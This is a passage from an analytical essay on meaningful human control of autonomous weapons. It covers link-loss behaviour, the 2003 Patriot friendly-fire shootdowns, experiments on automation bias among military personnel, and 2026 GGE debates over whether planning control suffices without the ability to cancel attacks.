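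There is a military case for letting a weapon continue its attack after the communications link fails, because a weapon that stops whenever this happens loses one of its main attractions and an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. DARPA tested this kind of operation in its CODE programme, where one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. According to *GURU*, some trials took place with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Türkiye's reading of the GGE's final report does not rule this out. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Group that references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. But a weapon that continues to attack without a link is under planning control alone, so no one can call off the attack if a bus arrives after the link fails.

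A weapon that returns after losing contact no longer endangers the area, can be saved, and may regain contact on the way. Returning requires enough fuel and a means of navigation that the enemy isn't also jamming, and a munition built for a one-way flight may have nowhere to return to.

Holding fire is the easiest response to reverse. The weapon keeps flying and observing, and may attack again once the operator is back in contact. This suits short interruptions, such as when a drone passes behind a hill. It is a bad choice for a gun defending a ship, because it could let a missile through. It also only postpones the decision about what to do with a drone that will eventually run out of fuel.

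Self-neutralisation is the most certain way to end the danger and may be the only option for a weapon that can't return. But the user loses the weapon, perhaps because of a fault that would have lasted a few seconds. The ICRC wants any autonomous weapon that does not allow timely human intervention to have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, and a back-up that deactivates the weapon. In 1907, states had already agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

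Designers also have to decide how long the link can be silent before the drone treats it as lost. In the example, the worst moment for the link to fail is just before 17 seconds, when the stop command is about to arrive. The drone needs one second to stop, so it would have to treat the link as lost after no more than 2 seconds of silence to break off in time. If it destroyed itself at that point, a brief interruption would be enough to lose the drone, so it makes more sense to combine the responses. The drone could break off and hold fire after 2 seconds, turn for home after several minutes, and neutralise itself only if it cannot get there.

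American rules have become less specific about what happens when communications degrade or fail. Under the 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms were not to select and engage targets in such cases unless someone had already selected them. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version omits this requirement, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits engagements to targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

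The 2023 directive has a more general rule for autonomous weapons. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. A weapon without a link cannot obtain input, so in that situation it would have to terminate. But this wording does not make losing the link in itself a reason to stop. A drone that loses its link with ten minutes of permitted search time left could go on attacking until that time runs out, unless one of the commander's constraints is that it stay in contact with the operator.

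## How well human supervisors catch a weapon's errors

An operator with a working link, enough time and the authority to intervene can still let a wrongful attack go ahead. The best-documented cases are from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks and killed three airmen. Many writers have since blamed such failures on automation bias, but in several recent experiments military participants showed less of it than the researchers expected.

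### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is far more to confuse it, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

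Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system interrogated the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

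They had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence, and American investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Most of the causes that the British inquiry identified lay outside that minute:

- Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on models from all over the world, not on the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.
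- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and nobody had loaded the Patriot battery with the codes for a second identification mode.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

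The inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had no other source of information to consult. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that even in automatic mode the system could not fire until somebody set a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available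 launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. One battery mistook the plane for a missile, the command centre agreed, and seconds later a second battery reported a missile too. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The second look failed on either account. If Hawley is right, an order that the director understood as preparation actually activated the weapon. If Central Command is right, several people checked the target, but the second battery's report added little because it could repeat the first one's mistake. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after launch, while Central Command's spokeswoman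 said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out how rarely a Patriot crew should have expected to see an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, and crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the eleven engagements Hawley counts, or 18%. As in the invented town, a large share of the attacks were wrong even though the error rate was very low.

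The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. The units made no more launches, but Hawley considers this restriction impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for approval. The units were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training, as well as better identification equipment and safe return corridors for aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry added a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The corridors and transponder measures would protect aircraft even if Patriot crews' judgement did not improve.

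The Army increased oversight of its engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Experiments on trust in military AI

Crews can also err by trusting a machine too little. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when there is good reason to accept it. A supervisor has to avoid trusting the machine either too much or too little, and measures against one error may make the other worse.

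The largest experiment on this question, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

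Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the probability of changing was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

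Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared the results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. A separate estimate, which covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as skill at the task, is 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, but made little distinction between algorithms and humans.

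The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion the much bigger problem. This figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes too many trials for that. It includes 516, and 236 cadets doing five easier rounds, with algorithmic advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with such advice in total. The analysis therefore seems to count cadets as having rejected the advice when their first answer was correct, the algorithm gave the same answer and they kept it.

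Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky came closer to a real targeting decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI targeting support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, particularly if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

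Participants' preference for human sources doesn't show whether they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Someone who approves 60% of the machine's targets and 70% of the analysts' may still approve the wrong ones. People may also be more careful when researchers are watching. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) made this point and contrasted the study's result with reports, cited in the study, that many operators in Gaza approved targets from an Israeli system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

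In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets played a gunner with a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached friendly soldiers. The cadets were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions.

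Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the explanation fits the other evidence. The gunners could see whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, while the Patriot crew saw only the symbol that the system had already assigned to the Tornado.

### How much an operator changes the outcome

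A person can have the power to stop every attack and still have almost no influence on which ones go ahead. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this influence. Their model measures causal responsibility, or how much the human contributes to the outcome, which can differ greatly from the blame a court would assign.

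The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain something is. In a simple case, the human share is

*H*(outcome | machine's output) / *H*(outcome),

where the top line is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's output. If the output always predicts what happens, the human share is 0%. If it is no help in predicting what happens, the share is 100%.

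Suppose that a weapon examines 2,000 vehicles, half of them lawful targets, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It proposes to attack 950 lawful targets and 50 civilian vehicles. An operator can veto any attack, but identifies only 80% of vehicles correctly and makes mistakes independently of the weapon. These figures are invented. Three operators might use the veto as follows:

| Operator's practice | Wrongful attacks stopped | Lawful attacks stopped | Human share |
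|---|---|---|---|
| Never vetoes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0% |
| Vetoes whenever their own view differs | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 40% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 62% |

The first operator is present for every attack and changes nothing. An operator who vetoed one proposal in a hundred at random would have a share of only 4%. Never using the veto isn't necessarily a sign of bias or laziness, because when the first operator disagrees with a proposed attack, the weapon is right 190 times out of 230. An operator who only wanted to be right as often as possible would always defer to it. Vetoing those 230 attacks would prevent 40 wrongful ones and give up 190 lawful ones, which makes sense if a wrongful attack is more than 4.75 times as bad as a missed target. Commanders who want operators to use the veto therefore have to tell them how many missed targets they will accept for each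 wrongful attack prevented.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop is weak evidence of control. The coin-tosser example shows that a high share doesn't establish control either, because it can come from arbitrary decisions. The model is therefore better at identifying operators who contribute little than at showing that an operator's contribution is useful. It also assumes a stable situation and full knowledge of the human's and machine's abilities, and it doesn't consider whether an operator's objection would come in time.

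### Schwarz's argument about the operator's judgement

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that AI weapon systems shape the human judgement that is supposed to control them, whereas the example treats the operator's ability to recognise vehicles as fixed. The system selects what operators see, presents people and objects as data to sort into categories, and sets the pace of work. Operators who work this way every day come to see the battlefield as the system presents it, and are less able to exercise the moral judgement that human control is meant to provide. They might therefore fail to notice a reason to object, even when they have the authority and time to do so.

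The Patriot offers some evidence that supervisors lose skills they rarely use. For twelve years, the Army had trained its tactical control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. In a briefing after the war, it admitted that some of their situational awareness skills had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The officers were then less able to notice when a track was not a ballistic missile. Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry, which they credit to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that soldiers who hand over ethical decisions will lose the ability to make them.

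Participants in the Israeli and Australian experiments resisted the machine or ignored it, but this is weak evidence against Schwarz's argument, because the experiments were brief and she is describing habits that form over months or years of use. A better objection is that maps, reports and human analysts also select and categorise what a commander sees. In practice, it matters most whether operators can still reach information that the system has not already interpreted, as the Australian gunners could and the Patriot crew could not.

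### How much training, design and lighter workloads help

Hawley thinks people are very poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then intervening well, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. He writes that such a weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are more hopeful. After studying accidents with Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, they argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

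The West Point study is the best available indication of what training might achieve. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public (8.3% compared with 18.2%). Training probably accounts for only part of this difference. The researchers did not assign anyone to be trained, and the cadets also came from a single country, answered three years later and had chosen a military career. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said that the results suggest training could be effective, but that the cadets' preparation is probably not representative of the American military today.

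Brief training on a new targeting system could even do harm by leaving operators more trusting than before. In the nine-country survey, people least familiar with AI had a 19% probability of changing an answer on the algorithm's advice. That probability rose to 29% as familiarity grew, and fell to 22% only among the most familiar. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases, including ones where the system is wrong, instead of rehearsing drills. He also thinks the Army moves people out of these jobs before they become proficient, a problem that training can't fix.

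In the Israeli experiments, a more informative interface eliminated the gap in approvals between the AI system and human analysts. This makes people more willing to act on the machine's output, which helps only when the output is right. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs prompt users to check a recommendation independently, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

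There is less evidence on workload. The harder rounds of the nine-country survey, which combined time pressure with better-hidden aircraft, raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an algorithm. Real changes in workload can be much bigger. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. That is more than 180 times as many, so unless the force adds reviewers, each target gets less than 1% of the attention it used to, a loss that good training and an excellent display could not make up for.

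### Which findings apply in combat

The Patriot inquiries are the only evidence in this section from people who supervised a real weapon in war. The causes they established, such as broad classification criteria and a crew's lack of other information, should apply to other weapons. The inquiries cannot show how often supervisors succeed, because there usually isn't an inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire.

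In both aircraft studies, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, and so had a judgement to defend, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous weapon usually sees the machine's classification first. The studies also allowed only errors of commission, in which participants acted on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. Omission is the main danger when a weapon attacks unless somebody stops it.

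The machines in these two studies were also wrong far more often than a weapon that an armed force would deploy. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A weapon that is right 999 times out of 1,000 gives its operator very little reason to check the next attack closely. As weapons improve, they should make fewer errors, but supervisors may catch a smaller share of them.

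Algorithm aversion probably applies most to planned strikes. The Israeli participants were reluctant to rely on the machine when many civilians might die, and a headquarters choosing the next day's targets has time to hesitate. A crew that thinks a missile is seconds away has a strong reason to believe what the screen shows. None of the percentages from these experiments therefore predicts how often a particular crew will catch errors. To estimate that, a force would have to insert false targets into long, otherwise uneventful exercises without warning the crew, and count how many the crew catches.

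## Whether planning control can be enough without action control

Supervisors miss some of a weapon's errors, and a weapon may be too fast to stop or out of contact. A force might therefore prefer to concentrate on setting limits beforehand and let the weapon run unsupervised. States disagreed in Geneva in September 2026 about whether this approach can satisfy the law, and writers on the ethics of these weapons disagree about whether it counts as human control.

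### The case for relying on limits set beforehand

Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, and the device switches the heating on and off automatically. The owner still controls the temperature, because everything the thermostat does follows from that setting. Wood thinks a weapon can extend its user's will in the same way if the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do.

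Users can limit what a weapon might attack in several ways. They can choose suitable hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and a time and place that suit the weapon's weaknesses. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. Its users should keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when tanks may be out but farmers probably aren't. Users can also require matching readings from several sensors before a weapon attacks, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not strike. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and he holds that people need to be in the policy loop.

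He adds that armies already use anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery, which no one directly controls up to the moment of impact. Requiring live oversight of every strike would rule these out too. Having a human present also doesn't guarantee control. An analyst who defers to targeting software has given up the decision, even if the software cannot fire anything. On this view, a carefully planned attack by an unsupervised weapon can involve more human control than an attack by a supervised one.

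Ordinary air strikes offer some support for the view that planning control can be enough. A case study in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, follows an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound at night in thick cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted the target. The pilot receives a description of it, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommendation on weapons and an estimate of civilian harm. The aircraft flies to where its satellite-guided bombs can reach the compound, a computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch without seeing the target. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask permission. The post concludes that control is spread across many people at different stages, and that whether the pilot controls the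 weapon may be the wrong question.

If this strike is acceptable, people can make the necessary legal judgements well before a bomb falls. But the strike offers only limited support for unsupervised weapons, because it differs from their use in two ways. The staff vetted one compound, which cannot move, whereas the planners of a Harpy mission may approve only a type of target. The strike also has a pilot, whom headquarters can radio at any time before the release if it learns that families have taken shelter in the compound.

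Devitt designed her advance control directive for periods when nobody can communicate with the weapon. She based it on medical advance care directives, which have helped some patients, such as people with dementia. But she reports extensive evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment beforehand. She warns that commanders planning for a confusing battlefield should expect similar problems. Still, she thinks commanders may be able to plan acceptable behaviour for a limited set of functions, partly because a machine will not reconsider what they authorised.

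The medical comparison also counts against using a directive alone. When a patient's directive takes effect, doctors and often a relative interpret it, and they may notice that the patient never imagined the present situation. Nobody can do this for a weapon that has no communication link.

Singapore gave the most practical argument for planning control when it spoke to the GGE on 1 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate described an air defence weapon facing threats only seconds away and doubted that a human could intervene meaningfully. Strictly requiring that a human be able to do so would mean forgoing the autonomous defence, and possibly losing the ship or base it protects.

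Wood's argument is sound as an account of control, but his idea of control is very broad. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls it, but uses that control negligently. Control in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that a weapon's use is lawful, and Wood does not claim that it does. He assumes that users act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and expects more precautions as the time and distance between launch and strike increase.

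The gap appears in Wood's own example. He imagines a thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning, and a colleague who may fall ill if the room is cold. If the owner forgets about the colleague's visit, Wood says, the owner is at fault but was still in control. But if the colleague decides at noon to come, the owner made no mistake that morning. The owner now knows that the room has to be warmer but can no longer adjust the thermostat.

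### Whether a duty to cancel requires the ability to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must also call off or interrupt an attack once it is apparent that the target has special protection or is no military objective, or that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm.

Read literally, the duty to cancel does not require any particular equipment. It applies only once the problem is apparent, and it cannot oblige anyone to do the impossible. If a gun crew fires a shell and then sees a child run towards the target, the crew breaks no rule by failing to call the shell back. Finland told the GGE that all weapons have a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. If Article 57 required people to be able to cancel until the moment of impact, it would outlaw most artillery.

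But a force could then escape the duty by removing the radio from its weapons, and the less it arranged to find out during an attack, the less it would have to do. A parent who has agreed to collect a child if the school nurse calls breaks that agreement by switching off the phone. The duty of constant care continues after launch, and Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. Together, these duties seem to support an obligation to use a weapon that someone can call off when doing so is feasible and would make civilians safer.

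Being able to cancel an attack matters much more when the attack lasts longer. Suppose that an event that would make the attack unlawful happens once every ten hours on average. The chance that it happens during a shell's 20-second flight is about 1 in 1,800, but over nine hours it is about 59%. Artillery is therefore a precedent for doing without a stop command for seconds or minutes, but not for most of a day. Anti-tank mines are a harder case for this argument, because they can wait for months and states still accept them. But states also have rules on recording, monitoring and self-destruction, which they would hardly need if control over the decision to lay a mine were enough.

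Finland also suggested that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point. This is an advantage over a shell. A Harpy, for example, breaks off if the radar it is diving towards stops emitting, without needing a link or an operator. But a weapon can respond only to changes that someone anticipated and its sensors can detect. The Harpy can't detect that the radar is now beside a school. An automatic abort is planning control, and it leaves people unable to act on information that only they have.

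### The dispute over direct and indirect control

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the GGE presented new wording on control on the morning of 1 September. Under this wording, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. He explained that he had added the condition so that indirect control would be permissible only once people had made that determination.

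The wording did not define "direct" or "indirect", and delegations used them differently. Sweden included control through technical systems. Czechia welcomed the phrase because people can exercise judgement before deployment, for instance by setting target profiles, limits on area and time, and conditions for ending the operation. Indirect control in this sense is largely planning control. But Czechia insisted that nobody may pass the legal judgement to another autonomous system. Sri Lanka called the distinction dangerously vague and feared that "indirect" would allow machines to carry out attacks without real-time supervision.

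Israel objected that the condition that followed could require a human determination for each specific use and did not sufficiently reflect control through measures taken beforehand. It proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL" ("laws" is the transcript's rendering of LAWS, lethal autonomous weapon systems). Israel's worry is reasonable if "each use" means each engagement, because nobody can make a separate determination about a vehicle that the weapon has not found yet. But its alternative condition does not require anyone to make a determination. A force cannot know that an attack will comply unless somebody assesses it first, since proportionality depends on what people expect.

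Norway and Pakistan had the opposite concern, that a determination before activation would by itself satisfy the paragraph. Pakistan's delegate pointed to the word "provided". Under that wording, the determination would replace control instead of being the reason for it, because a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of how far it could constrain the weapon afterwards.

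Both countries supported a proposal from Ireland, although Norway wanted to add a reference to changing circumstances. Under Ireland's text, control would not have to be constant or direct. But people would have to retain both the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland maintained that state practice already meets this standard. It wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely.

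Germany found Ireland's text simpler than the chair's sentence but suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system", which could imply constant oversight. Finland suggested the same deletion, and Singapore objected to the phrase, citing its air defence example. Norway replied that the capacity need not be constant. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. On this reading, Ireland's text might still allow Singapore's weapon, because the law can hardly require a new judgement in the few seconds when nobody could make one. The text would be much harder to reconcile with a munition that is out of contact for hours.

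Not everyone who criticised the chair's sentence wanted action control. Switzerland said that a prior assessment is not enough by itself because forces must also implement technical and operational measures. A weapon with a fixed boundary, a reliable timer and a cap on engagements might meet that demand with nobody watching it. Austria went further, rejecting any suggestion that a one-off authorisation was enough, and wanted the text to mention reassessment explicitly. Reassessment during an attack is of little use unless someone can pass the result to the weapon.

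The ICRC told the Group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Planning alone could sometimes be enough. If a weapon hunts submarines for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea, its effects will be much the same whether or not anyone supervises it. But the ICRC also considers the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time mandatory. Its position therefore allows automatic neutralisation in place of an operator's command, but rules out weapons that cannot be stopped.

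The United States did not want control to become a legal standard. In March it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In September it said that existing law does not require a specific determination of compliance and that making one is not always possible in practice. It agreed that people must give effect to their judgements, but said they can do so indirectly and through measures taken before use. It noted that automated controls have served this purpose for decades.

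The American delegation responded to Ireland's concern about long gaps between judgement and effect by proposing a measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling engagements, or otherwise monitoring the weapon and intervening, "to the extent feasible". The delegation considers certain assessments and civilian-harm measures always necessary, and feasibility affects only how thorough they are. Intervention, however, is sometimes not feasible at all. In the terms used here, the United States would always require some planning control but would require action control only where circumstances allow it.

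Pakistan thought the remaining disagreement was about the difference between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander may prepare an attack with great care and still be unable to stop it. If giving effect to a judgement means only acting diligently, that commander has done enough.

The American position is reasonable for a weapon that loses its link unexpectedly, but "feasible" is a weak safeguard when designers determine what is feasible. India told the Group that the ability to deactivate a weapon is a design feature. If a state buys a munition without a data link, cancelling an attack will be infeasible on every mission. For the safeguard to work, reviewers would have to consider both whether the launched weapon had a link and whether the force could have obtained and used one that did.

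### Requirements that vary with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single answer for all weapons. They start from three purposes of human control. It must catch failures that engineered safeguards miss. It must allow courts to hold a person responsible if the weapon does something that would otherwise be a war crime. And it must ensure that moral agents, not machines, make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

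They then use these purposes to criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which control at the planning stage is enough. They think it may work for targets that a force has mapped in advance, but it is largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during a mission, because the state still owes civilians a duty of care when its agents can no longer influence what happens. A ban on all autonomy would also be wrong, because it would cover the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, whose use against incoming missiles and shells has gone largely unchallenged.

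Their solution is a strict default with exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, an earlier report for ICRAC, describe the exceptions that states might agree on:

| Weapon or use | Minimum human control |
|---|---|
| The default | A human chooses the target, possibly from a program's suggestions |
| Targets that people have identified and mapped in advance | A human approves the attack |
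| Targets that appear during a mission, in a structured setting where a human has confirmed that there are no civilians | A human approves the attack |
| Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them | A human supervises and can override or abort |

Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming would all count in favour of stricter control, because they make a weapon less predictable. The requirements therefore vary a great deal, but full autonomy after activation is never acceptable, so planning control alone is not enough in any of these cases.

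That seems too strict for the weapon hunting submarines in an empty sea, where a supervisor would have almost nothing to add. Exceptions would also need international agreement, and if states negotiated them under the CCW's consensus rule, one government could block an exception for a weapon that protects another country's sailors. Even so, a strict default rightly puts the burden of proof on the force that wants to launch an unsupervised weapon. That force would have to explain why supervision is unnecessary, and critics would not have to predict exactly how the attack might go wrong.

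Amoroso and Tamburrini also have the stronger argument about responsibility, at least for some errors. They fear that a commander could escape blame by citing a bizarre and unexpected software error. Wood would reply that users who accept a known risk remain responsible for the result. This is convincing if the weapon attacks a bulldozer and its users knew that it confuses bulldozers with tanks, but less so if it attacks a school bus because of a flaw that no test had revealed. A supervisor might have stopped the attack on the bus, and one who saw it and did nothing would have difficulty blaming the software.

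### An air defence gun at sea and a munition over a town

The crew of a Phalanx can see what is near the ship when they switch the gun to automatic. Few civilian objects approach the way a missile does, so the crew's decision can cover almost every attack the gun is likely to make over the next few minutes. Requiring that they also be able to abort each engagement in the seconds available would add little protection for civilians.

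But a gun can stay in automatic mode much longer than a single engagement lasts. Over several hours, the ship may sail from open ocean into a strait full of helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The crew then have minutes, not seconds, to see that conditions have changed and switch the gun out of automatic, so Singapore's argument does not apply to this decision. For the gun, planning control can be enough during an engagement, but the crew still need action control between engagements, which they have in practice because they are on the ship.

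The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can search for radars for up to nine hours after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy may meanwhile move a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to somewhere near a school or hospital. Suppose a munition has been searching over a town for three hours when a reconnaissance drone shows a radar in a hospital courtyard. The radar is still a military objective, but the expected harm to patients may now make an attack on it unlawful. If the staff chose a munition with no link, they know they should call off the attack but cannot, and can only hope that the enemy leaves the radar switched off.

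With a link to the drone, they could cancel the attack, but only because the drone had detected the hospital. Action control over such a weapon therefore requires both a stop command and a second source of information about the places it might strike.

Planners could also make the munition acceptable without a link by limiting it much more. They could cut the search to ten minutes, restrict it to a freshly observed area outside the town, and have the munition destroy itself when time runs out. It would then be much more like an artillery shell, but the force would lose most of the nine-hour search that made the weapon attractive.

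Planning control is therefore enough if nothing people could learn after activation is likely to change their decision. It can also be enough if they could not act on new information in time, provided that the attack was lawful on the information available at activation and no feasible alternative would make civilians safer. The gun usually meets one of these conditions during an engagement, but a munition that searches a town for hours meets neither.

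### Whether supervision can make up for loose limits

The law gives little support to the reverse argument, that strict limits are unnecessary if an operator can stop any attack. The duties to verify targets and choose suitable weapons fall on the people who plan an attack or decide on it, so they apply before the operator acts. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what in the area might trigger it has already failed in those duties, even if the operator then stops every wrongful attack.

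The draft requires that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. The United States delegate thought "can" too weak, because being able to limit the effects does not satisfy the rules on attacks. People have to limit them as far as the rules require. Likewise, having a stop command that nobody uses does not satisfy those rules.

Loose limits also give the supervisor far more errors to catch. In the invented example of one recogniser in different places, the weapon made an average of 0.2 wrongful selections on the road near a base and 20 in the town. If a supervisor in the town stopped 80% of the wrongful attacks, which would be better than most supervisors have managed in practice, four would still go ahead, twenty times as many as on the road with no supervisor. To match the road's average, the supervisor would have to stop 99% of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that supervision can become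 perfunctory as attacks get faster, and that automation bias is worse when people can only override what a machine has already decided.

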